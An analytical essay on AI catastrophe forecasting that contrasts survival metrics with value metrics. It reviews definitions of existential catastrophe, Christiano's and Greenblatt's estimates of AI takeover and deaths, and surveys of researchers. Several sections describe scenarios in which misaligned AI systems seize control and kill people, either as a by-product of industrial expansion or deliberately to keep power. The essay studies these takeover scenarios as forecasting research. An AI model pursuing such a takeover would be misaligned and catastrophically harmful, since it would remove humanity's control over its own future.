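# Why survival metrics and value metrics diverge in AI catastrophe forecasting

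## What a survival forecast counts and what it leaves out

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster for humanity, usually by a stated date. Researchers and company executives give single percentages in interviews and essays, while surveys, forecasting tournaments and betting markets collect forecasts in larger numbers. Most of these forecasts use a survival metric, which counts deaths, population collapse or extinction. A value metric measures how good an outcome is, as a share of a stated benchmark. The two can diverge because people may survive the arrival of powerful AI but afterwards have neither freedom nor any say in what happens to them. A survival metric gives that future the same score as one in which people flourish.

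Two people can therefore both say "10 percent" and mean different events. The confusion is worst with p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, which has no agreed definition. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The article gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and around 20 percent for Elon Musk. Amodei's figure is for "a catastrophic outcome", and we can't tell from the similar percentages whether Hinton and Musk mean the same events.

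Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and a further 30 percent chance that AI systems take control of the world but leave people alive. A second forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of any permanent loss of control, including a 2 percent chance of extinction. Both may report a p(doom) of 10 percent, although their estimates differ by a factor of five for extinction and a factor of four for loss of control. *Taboo P(doom)*, an online essay about the term, argues that these outcomes plausibly call for different interventions and deserve different starting probabilities. It also notes that the term can mean the chance that a bad outcome will happen or the chance that it is already inevitable. Someone who thinks disaster is likely but preventable would give a high number for the first meaning and a low number for the second.

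### The outcomes a forecast can count

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future along three dimensions: whether humans are alive, whether they have enough civilizational capacity to rebuild, and whether they have meaningful influence over civilization's direction. Humans can stay alive and still lose either of the other two. Dividing the possibilities slightly more finely gives six classes of outcome.

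| Outcome | What remains | On a survival metric | On a value metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Most people, and the means to rebuild | Little or nothing, unless deaths pass a threshold | Small loss |
| Mass death | Far fewer people | Large loss | Small or very large, depending on recovery |
| Extinction | No humans | Total loss | Total loss, unless successors of value take over |
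| Irreversible collapse | Survivors who can never rebuild | Only the deaths along the way | Nearly total loss |
| Disempowerment with survivors | People, perhaps prosperous, without influence | No loss | Anything from slight to nearly total |
| Survival with a poor future | People whose world falls far short of what it could be | No loss | The size of the shortfall, possibly worse than extinction |

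A forecast of mass death needs a threshold. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a threshold of a single disaster that kills at least 10 percent of everyone alive. The Black Death may have crossed it. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but civilization there did not collapse. It ranks among the worst events in history by deaths, but the loss is small on a value metric with a horizon of thousands of years, because almost everything humanity might go on to do was still possible afterwards.

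*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Going from peace to the 99 percent war adds 99 times as many deaths as going from that war to extinction. Parfit thought the final 1 percent mattered far more, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would forfeit that future. A forecaster who asks only about extinction in effect adopts Parfit's view instead of counting deaths. But Parfit's reason depends on the future that survivors would have, so it offers little reassurance about outcomes in which survivors can build nothing or have no say in what anyone builds.

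The classes also overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. For example, people might lose their influence first and die out later. Sienicki and Sienicki define an existential outcome as at least one of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and they warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each as if they were independent. They split the total probability into a part that runs through a civilization-scale catastrophe and a part that does not. The second part includes gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems piece by piece without any acute disaster. A survey question that begins with an event killing some share of the population omits this second part.

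Survival metrics do have the practical advantage that anyone can check whether humans are alive on a given date. A collapse or loss of influence can't be confirmed as permanent on that date, because failure to recover by then does not prove that recovery will never come.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The established term for the wider set of losses is existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end prematurely the intelligent life that began on Earth or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition covers four classes, the first of which is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity,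 but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, a civilization reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them permanently. People or their descendants may therefore still be alive in the last three classes. Bostrom observed that most discussion up to then had dealt only with extinction.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts such catastrophes by what remains: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia in which civilization is intact but has "little or no value". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord describes potential as the value of the best worlds humanity can still realistically reach.

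In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) value the clarity of extinction as a concept and recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do. They then imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Someone who counts extinctions would date the catastrophe to the eruption, even though most of the damage came with the takeover. If the regime were an AI system instead, a forecasting question on whether AI will cause human extinction this century would resolve to "no" in a world that had already lost nearly everything.

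In their next example, people under the regime have a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so it's unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe when people will almost certainly never escape but still might. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Under this definition, losing the last hope of escape would be a second catastrophe.

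*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. In a footnote, Carlsmith explains why the definitions do not coincide. If potential means the best future still open, then a dictatorship or an AI system in charge of the world may leave that potential untouched, because whoever is in control could still choose a splendid future, however unlikely they are to do so. A definition by expected value takes those probabilities into account, but it depends on how good the future was going to be, about which people disagree. Learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought could also count as a catastrophe under this definition, because it would lower the expected value of the future even though nothing had happened to it. Carlsmith leaves the matter open and works with a loose version of Ord's idea,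 an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take.

The bad-news problem has a reasonable answer. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a dictatorship that is permanent without its subjects knowing it. The day they find out is terrible, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves gets this result by considering what an event causes, not what it is evidence for. Ord's book had suggested another definition of potential, the expected value if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves rejects it because a permanent dictatorship is frightening only to the extent that nobody expects it to follow the best policy. Greaves concludes that a sensible account of "potential" makes the definition based on it equivalent to the one based on expected value.

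### Expected value loss

All these definitions still divide outcomes into catastrophes and the rest. A full value metric has no dividing line. Let v be the value of an outcome as a share of the benchmark, so that v = 1 for a future as good as the benchmark and v = 0 for extinction. This zero point fits Greaves' way of measuring the value of humanity's future, as the amount that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. With p for the probability of each outcome:

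Expected value loss = 1 − (sum of p × v over all outcomes)

Extinction adds nothing to the sum, so only surviving futures count towards it. Multiplying the chance of survival by the average v of the futures in which people survive gives the same total, and the loss separates into two parts:

Expected value loss = P(extinction) + P(survival) × (1 − average v given survival)

An extinction forecast gives only P(extinction). It leaves out how far the futures where people survive fall short of the benchmark. If no future can beat the benchmark, that shortfall is zero only when every such future reaches it.

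If the probability of extinction is 5 percent and the average v among surviving futures is 0.50, expected value is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 and the expected loss is 0.525. Extinction accounts for 0.05 of that loss, less than a tenth. Suppose a policy cuts extinction risk to 3 percent, perhaps by putting AI development under tight central control, but lowers the average v to 0.45. Expected value falls to 0.97 × 0.45 = 0.4365, even though the chance of survival rises by two percentage points.

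*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, splits a policy's effect into the gain in safety times the old average value, plus the new level of safety times the change in average value. The essay applies this split to existential catastrophe, but it works equally well for extinction. Here the safety part is 0.02 × 0.50 = +0.01 and the quality part is 0.97 × (−0.05) = −0.0485, for a total change of −0.0385. To break even, the policy would have to keep the average v at about 0.49. When survival is already likely, a small gain in safety offsets only a small decline in the quality of what survives.

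The essay's example is a world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but lastingly increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable. On balance, this government would lower the future's expected value. Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, still favors it, because a 5 percent decline is too mild to count as a catastrophe. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and said that it has no absolute validity. The best defense of the rule is that likely futures may fall into two distinct groups, very good and nearly worthless, with little in between. If so, the probability of existential catastrophe is close to the expected value loss. The probability of extinction still may not be, because many people could be alive in a nearly worthless future.

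*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the two-group picture. Groups with different values may divide up the resources of the future, for instance, and the total value could then land anywhere in the range. The probability of existential catastrophe then depends heavily on the threshold for how much expected value must be lost. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90 percent of expected value but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. In the example before the policy, the surviving futures could be of two kinds, with a 57 percent chance of one worth 0.7 and a 38 percent chance of one worth 0.2. Their average value is still 0.50. An event that puts humanity on course for the poorer future reduces expected value from 0.475 to 0.2, a loss of 58 percent. This counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent, so the total probability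 of existential catastrophe is 43 percent with the lower threshold and 5 percent with the higher one. The expected value loss is 0.525 in both cases.

### Today's world or the best attainable one

Every v depends on a benchmark, and the two obvious candidates are the world as it is now and the best world humanity could reach. The worked example used the best attainable world. Suppose that world would be four times as good as today's. Measured against today, the average surviving future scores 2.0, expected value is 0.95 × 2.0 = 1.90, and the expected "loss" is −0.90, which is a large gain. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about what will happen can therefore report that humanity stands to lose about half of the attainable value or that it stands to do very well. The policy is still bad on either scale, since it lowers expected value from 1.90 to about 1.75 when measured against today.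 A benchmark that only changes the unit can change the size and even the sign of the reported loss, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

People who choose different benchmarks often disagree about what has value, which can also change how they rank futures. Those who start from today's world are likely to ask about the health, income and freedom of people now alive, while those who start from the best attainable world tend to count everyone who could ever live. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives, and that a civilization spreading through space and running minds on computers could support 10^52. If only the number of lives counts, a happy humanity that stays on Earth for a billion years while AI systems keep the rest of the universe for themselves would have a v of about 10^−36. The same future might well score above 1 against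 today's world.

Few people's intuitions follow the bare count. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people. It expresses doubt that any better future could justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction. Anyone who refuses the gamble is giving the utopia a v of more than 0.001, however large the alternative. Bostrom says that no one can judge how serious a risk is before choosing a standard of evaluation, so a value forecast that doesn't state its standard has the same defect as an undefined p(doom).

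### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction is set at zero, but some futures score lower. A future full of suffering, with few good lives to offset it, has a negative v, so its shortfall from the benchmark is greater than 1. Suppose a policy moves two percentage points of probability from extinction to a surviving future with v = −0.5. Extinction risk falls from 5 to 3 percent and every survival metric improves, but expected value drops by 0.01, even if no one in the other futures is worse off.

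The zero point is open to dispute in both directions. If AI systems with lives worth living replaced humanity, the end of *Homo sapiens* might still leave considerable value in the world. Greaves and Bostrom both include such successors in their definitions of the thing whose loss matters. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI agents may turn out to be right, but wants people to choose it rather than have it forced on them by systems they no longer control. In the other direction, Greaves lists reasons why some philosophers deny that early extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. Some give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, and others point to the harm humans do to other species. On such views, the average surviving future may score below zero, in which case a lower probability of extinction would be bad.

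The possibility of vast suffering is also a problem for the view that a pleasant, modest future is about as good as things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this common-sense utopia with a solar system whose resources all go to supporting beings in agony. It argues that making the utopia ten times larger does not seem to make it ten times better, but finds it fairly plausible that a hell ten times larger is ten times worse. If value has an upper limit near the utopia but no lower limit, the possible losses are far larger than the possible gains, because the worst future would fill all of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach with suffering. On those assumptions, a probability of that future above one in 10^22 would make the expected value of human survival negative.

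## Paul Christiano's separate odds of takeover, mass death and a ruined future

To calculate an expected value loss, we need a separate probability for each outcome, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide. In April 2023, Paul Christiano published separate answers to several versions of the p(doom) question because some people had misread a few numbers he gave on a podcast. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and had earlier led similar work at OpenAI.

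Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping. The figure is the sum of a 15 percent chance that human-built AI systems take over and a 7 percent chance that only the smarter systems they build do.

Christiano gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those points. The other 9 come from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change soon afterwards.

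His broadest estimate was a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. That total consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 for other mass death, and 15 for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy". A question about mass death covers only 20 of the 46 points, because it excludes those other mistakes and any takeover without mass death.

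| Outcome | Probability | Counts as mass death |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most people dead within ten years | 11% | Yes |
| Takeover, without mass death in that time | 11% | No |
| Most people dead for other reasons | 9% | Yes |
| Other irreversible mistakes | 15% | No |
| None of these | 54% | No |

A forecasting question about deaths caused by AI could miss even more. If AI speeds up technological change and something else then kills people, Christiano wouldn't say they died "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. Someone resolving the question strictly might count only the 11 percentage points from takeover.

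Christiano expected some survivors mainly because AI systems might care slightly about humans. He thought this concern could come, for example, from commonsense morality or from the complicated, messy values an AI system might end up with.

He also warned readers not to rely on his numbers. He said they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 percent the next and 33 percent the day after. Only the 15 percent had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. The estimates already account for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. He thought the 15 percent would be more like 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid a takeover.

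### One forecast, several value losses

Christiano gave no figure for how bad the 26 points would be. He thought a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future but would be pretty bad in expectation. One reader pointed out that dystopias without mass death could range from something like George Orwell's *1984* to maximally efficient torture.

Suppose that mass death destroys all the value of the future, that the 54 percent of futures with none of these outcomes lose nothing, and that the remaining 26 points lose an average share L:

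Expected value loss = 0.20 + 0.26 × L

The total loss is about 43 percent if L is 90 percent, 33 percent if L is 50 percent, and about 23 percent if L is 10 percent. Only the valuation changes across these cases, so two people could accept all of Christiano's probabilities and still report totals that differ by a factor of almost two.

L can differ between takeover and the other mistakes. Someone who expects AI rulers to treat people fairly well might set L at 50 percent for a takeover with survivors and 90 percent for the other mistakes. The total is then 20 + 5.5 + 13.5 = 39 percent.

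The other two assumptions are also open to challenge. Christiano defined mass death as the death of more than half of humanity, after which any survivors might rebuild. If mass death destroyed 80 percent of the value on average, each total would drop by 4 points. The futures that avoid all these disasters may still fall short of the benchmark. If they fell short by 10 percent on average, each total would rise by 5.4 points.

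The gap between 23 and 43 percent is no wider than the day-to-day swings Christiano described in his answers. Better forecasting might reduce those swings, but the gap would remain even if he knew every probability exactly.

### Deaths after the ten-year window

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI at 11 percent, which suggests that half of takeovers would kill most people in that time. The share that eventually do so could be higher, because a takeover might spare people at first and kill them later. One reader calculated that if another 3 percentage points of takeover ended this way, the share would rise to 14 out of 22, or 64 percent.

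Those 3 points would move into the group that loses everything. The total loss would then rise from about 23 to about 25 percent if L is 10 percent, but would barely change if L is 90 percent. The length of the window therefore matters most to people who think life under AI rule would be nearly as good as the alternative.

Forecasters also disagree about how much of "doom" is death. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts his p(doom) at about 12 percent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent at least, so extinction makes up three quarters or more of his total. Mass death makes up 43 percent of Christiano's 46 points, and extinction must make up less. One commenter gave a p(doom) of 60 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2050. Buterin and the commenter nearly agree about extinction by 2050, but their p(doom)s differ by a factor of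 five. Part of that difference may come from the 2050 deadline, which applies only to the extinction estimates.

### How many people a takeover might kill

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, later estimated the death toll in more detail in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about half of the people now living to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

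Greenblatt starts with the case where AI systems hold effectively all power and have no reason to keep people alive. Everyone would then die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, which might go as far as boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive to do so might be enough.

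Christiano thinks it perhaps 85 percent likely that AI systems would have at least a weak motive to spare humans, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a weak motive would fail anyway, for example because the AI systems are impatient, are caught in an industrial race with one another, or never get around to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a weak motive exists and is enough. After small adjustments for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.

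People could also die in the takeover itself, because killing large numbers of them might help AI systems seize or keep power. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill around 25 percent of people, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. AI systems that actively want to kill humans add perhaps another 4 percent chance of extinction. Together with the risk from industrial expansion, these bring the total chance of extinction to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, around 35 percent of people die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

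Christiano's definition of death includes changing people without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, for instance by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. These people would still be biologically alive, so his death toll already includes some of the harm that a value metric would record as a loss among survivors.

The estimate depends heavily on that weak motive. One commenter on the post gave AI systems at most a 10 to 15 percent chance of caring about humans even a little, arguing that training good enough to instill real concern for people would probably also have prevented the takeover. Levin objects in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back, so he doubts that many would die passively and incidentally as industry expanded. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

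If we apply Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction given takeover to Christiano's 22 percent chance of takeover, the chance of extinction through takeover is 5.5 percent. Christiano gives another 9 percent to mass death from other causes. Even if all of that were extinction, a question about extinction would cover only 14.5 of the 46 percentage points he assigns to a ruined future. This figure is rough because the two define takeover slightly differently and Greenblatt allows 300 years for extinction.

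Greenblatt wrote that whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. Christiano thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 10, 50 or 90 percent, but not very much for his own priorities. Both regarded a takeover as bad even if some people survived.

### Extinction and control in historical comparisons

Greenblatt and Christiano relied on their own judgment about a situation with no precedent. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff instead began with reference classes, which are sets of past events similar to the one being forecast. The 2023 forecast concerned superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Depending on how Freitas-Groff combined the classes, the average chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 was between about 0.03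 and 4 percent. For AGI control over the resources people now have, the average was between about 16 and 26 percent.

The figures below are weighted averages over fifty years for five of the six classes.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% of other species | 6.0% of resources |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% chance | 13.7% chance of transforming society |
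| AI systems to date | 0.07% chance | 30.5% of the economy |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% chance | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 20% of resources |

Most of the control figures are shares rather than probabilities, so they don't show that control is several times likelier than extinction, though they may seem to. A figure of 20 percent could mean a one-in-five chance that AGI controls everything or a certainty that it controls a fifth. A value metric can use either. If value is proportional to resources and AGI does nothing worthwhile with its share, the expected loss of value equals AGI's expected share. Freitas-Groff didn't assume this and pointed out that AGI control could even increase human potential. The extinction figure leaves out permanent disempowerment, so the risk of existential catastrophe should fall between the extinction and control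 figures.

Extinction and control are about equal for intelligent species, a common comparison in arguments about AI risk. The gap comes from the other classes, and some of their control figures are hard to read as losses. Governments, for example, spend much of what they control on the people they govern. The extinction figure for inventions is also shaky. Since nobody has observed human extinction, the figure depends heavily on the probability Freitas-Groff assumed before looking at any history. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and full of subjective judgment calls.

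### The September 2026 dispute

Extinction odds became a public controversy on September 8, 2026, when the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claimed that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Hubinger's number as the odds of human extinction, which is the natural reading of a post about AI killing "all humans".

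Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made the broader claim, writing in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The phrase in brackets allows for futures in which people survive. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* omitted that phrase and reported the claim as being only about extinction.

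Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on September 9. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. If developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could die". He gave no probability that most people would die after a loss of control, and he did not mention extinction.

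News reports often blurred the difference. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano on loss of control under a headline about extinction. The Next Web listed him among the researchers who backed Coxon's warning, although it reported loss of control and the possible deaths separately. By contrast, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) opened by presenting the resignation as part of a wider concern that AI could "elude human control".

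Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted both of Christiano's steps in the right order. But to show that leading figures had long shared Hubinger's position, it listed Hinton's estimate for extinction alongside Musk's for an unspecified "risk" and Amodei's for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

The same confusion affects the rebuttals. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, according to The Next Web, though he regarded cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks. His objection applies to Hubinger but not to Christiano, who could be right about a permanent loss of control even if no AI system ever killed everyone. Hinton has raised a more general doubt, and Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

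### Christiano's lectures in Toronto

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's opening claim in November's Hinton Lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if AI development went ahead as fast as possible. He described a world in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly after. Even if they didn't, he said, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

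Wells' subtitle summarized this as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than anything in the quoted passages. Christiano's 2023 numbers suggest that half of takeovers would kill most people, so a 50 percent chance of takeover would mean about a 25 percent chance of mass death. That estimate applies only to development at full speed.

The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, was closer to Christiano's words. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. But the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half, and the headline does not show that the lecture was mainly about takeover.

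Another of his estimates combined death and disempowerment, so it doesn't show the probability of death alone. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI stops his listeners from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. Wilkins also applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", while Wells reported it as a three-year estimate.

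An interview published on November 16, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), was clearer. Patel asked Christiano whether he meant the risk of AI systems "taking over or disempowering humanity". Christiano said yes and put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), which covered the interview, described the number as a takeover risk in both the headline and the text.

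Christiano's one-year estimate rose from 4 percent to around 10 percent in about two months. The lecture's 20 percent doesn't contradict the 10 percent estimate, because collateral damage can disrupt or end people's lives without a takeover. These newer estimates don't include separate odds of mass death or of other irreversible mistakes, so they can't replace the 2023 numbers in a calculation of value lost.

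## Surveys of researchers and the wording of the question

Christiano wrote his own questions, so he could treat takeover and mass death separately. Survey respondents have to use the outcome the designers chose, which might be extinction, disempowerment, "existential catastrophe" or a drastic loss of value. In two surveys from 2021, overlapping groups of researchers answered differently worded questions, so the surveys look like a test of how much the choice of outcome matters.

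### Two surveys of AI risk researchers in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who studied the long-term risks of AI. They worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and several research institutes, including Bensinger's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Forty-four replied. In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", but he named a different cause in each. When the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, the median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30 percent. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, the median was 30 percent and the mean about 40 percent.

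This is a value metric with a threshold, because it counts any future that falls far enough short, whether or not anyone dies. In a survey of 75 people published the same year, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked instead for the probability of an "existential catastrophe" due to AI at any point in time, using Bostrom's definition of the term. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent.

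Judging by the definitions alone, those figures should have been higher than Bensinger's. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted every catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes deliberate misuse and futures where people survive but use AI so poorly that they stay far below their potential. Bensinger's question about deployers leaves out cases where AI does what a malicious owner wants.

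Some of the gap comes from who replied. MIRI is known for pessimism about AI, and its staff gave a mean of 80 percent on the question about deployers. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey (19 percent), but only 1 of 43 in the other (2 percent). Without those five, Bensinger's mean would drop from 40 to about 35 percent. Another 17 respondents named no affiliation, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI. Leaving out both groups lowers the mean to 28 percent, close to the other survey's 23, but the median is still 26 percent, compared with 10 in the other survey. Even this comparison is uneven, because the other survey's median includes 32 people who named no affiliation.

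The answer formats differed too. Bensinger asked for a probability. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of 33 options that started at 0.0001 percent, with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90. Bensinger suspected that such a list makes low answers look normal. Formats can have large effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway.

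The remaining possible explanation is the wording. Someone who helped run the second survey thought "existential catastrophe" and "drastically less than it could have been" meant basically the same thing, but that the latter sounds more likely. Some respondents may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition.

Comments from Bensinger's respondents show how much one person's answer could change with their reading of the question. One gave 20 percent as a compromise between a higher figure for a great future that could have been drastically better and a lower figure for a future that is destroyed or has negative value. Another gave 50 percent on the question about deployers but said a narrow reading would lower it to about 15 percent. A third gave 56 percent but would have said 38 percent on a literal reading. However, the last two were unsure about the cause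 of the loss, so their comments don't show how much the description of the outcome affects the answers.

The word "drastically" was open to interpretation. Bensinger would call the loss of 10 percent of all reachable galaxies an existential catastrophe, while Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 percent chance of losing all of the future's value and a 20 percent chance of losing 40 percent of it. The expected loss is 18 percent, but the researcher would answer 30 percent under Bensinger's threshold and 10 percent under Ord's. Those answers happen to match the medians of the two surveys.

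Bensinger had left the threshold vague because many AI catastrophe scenarios are so extreme that it wouldn't matter whether the line was at 50 or 80 percent. He later said he would probably have included a number. One reader suggested asking people what share of the future's value they expected to be lost, instead of asking for a probability.

These surveys differed in sample, answer format and wording, so we can't say how much of the remaining gap in the medians is due to wording. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign different wordings to people in the same group.

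### One question for extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did assign wordings at random, although it varied the cause and the deadline more than the outcome. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Most answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also rated the long-run impact of AI on a separate scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The percentages in the last column are from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

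| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI's long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

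Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high and a mean about three points higher. With samples this large, a three-point difference would rarely arise by chance, and the smaller 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5 and 15.7 percent. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to picture and so raise the estimate.

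The discrepancy was even larger in the questions about when AI would overtake people. Researchers gave 2047 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. They warn that if small changes in wording affect the answers this much, even an average of many answers is not an accurate guide.

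None of the three versions separated extinction from disempowerment, so a mean of 16.2 percent could consist almost entirely of extinction or of futures in which everybody lives. Greenblatt's estimates put extinction at about a quarter of AI takeovers, and the same split here would make the chance of extinction about 4 percent. Buterin's numbers imply that extinction makes up at least three quarters of the total, which would make it 12 percent or more.

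How much this matters depends on how bad disempowerment is. If it destroys 90 percent of the future's value, the expected loss is about 15 percent with Greenblatt's split and 16 percent with Buterin's. If it destroys only 20 percent, the expected losses are about 6.5 and 13 percent. A question that combines extinction and disempowerment therefore works fairly well for people who think the two are nearly as bad as each other, but poorly for everyone else.

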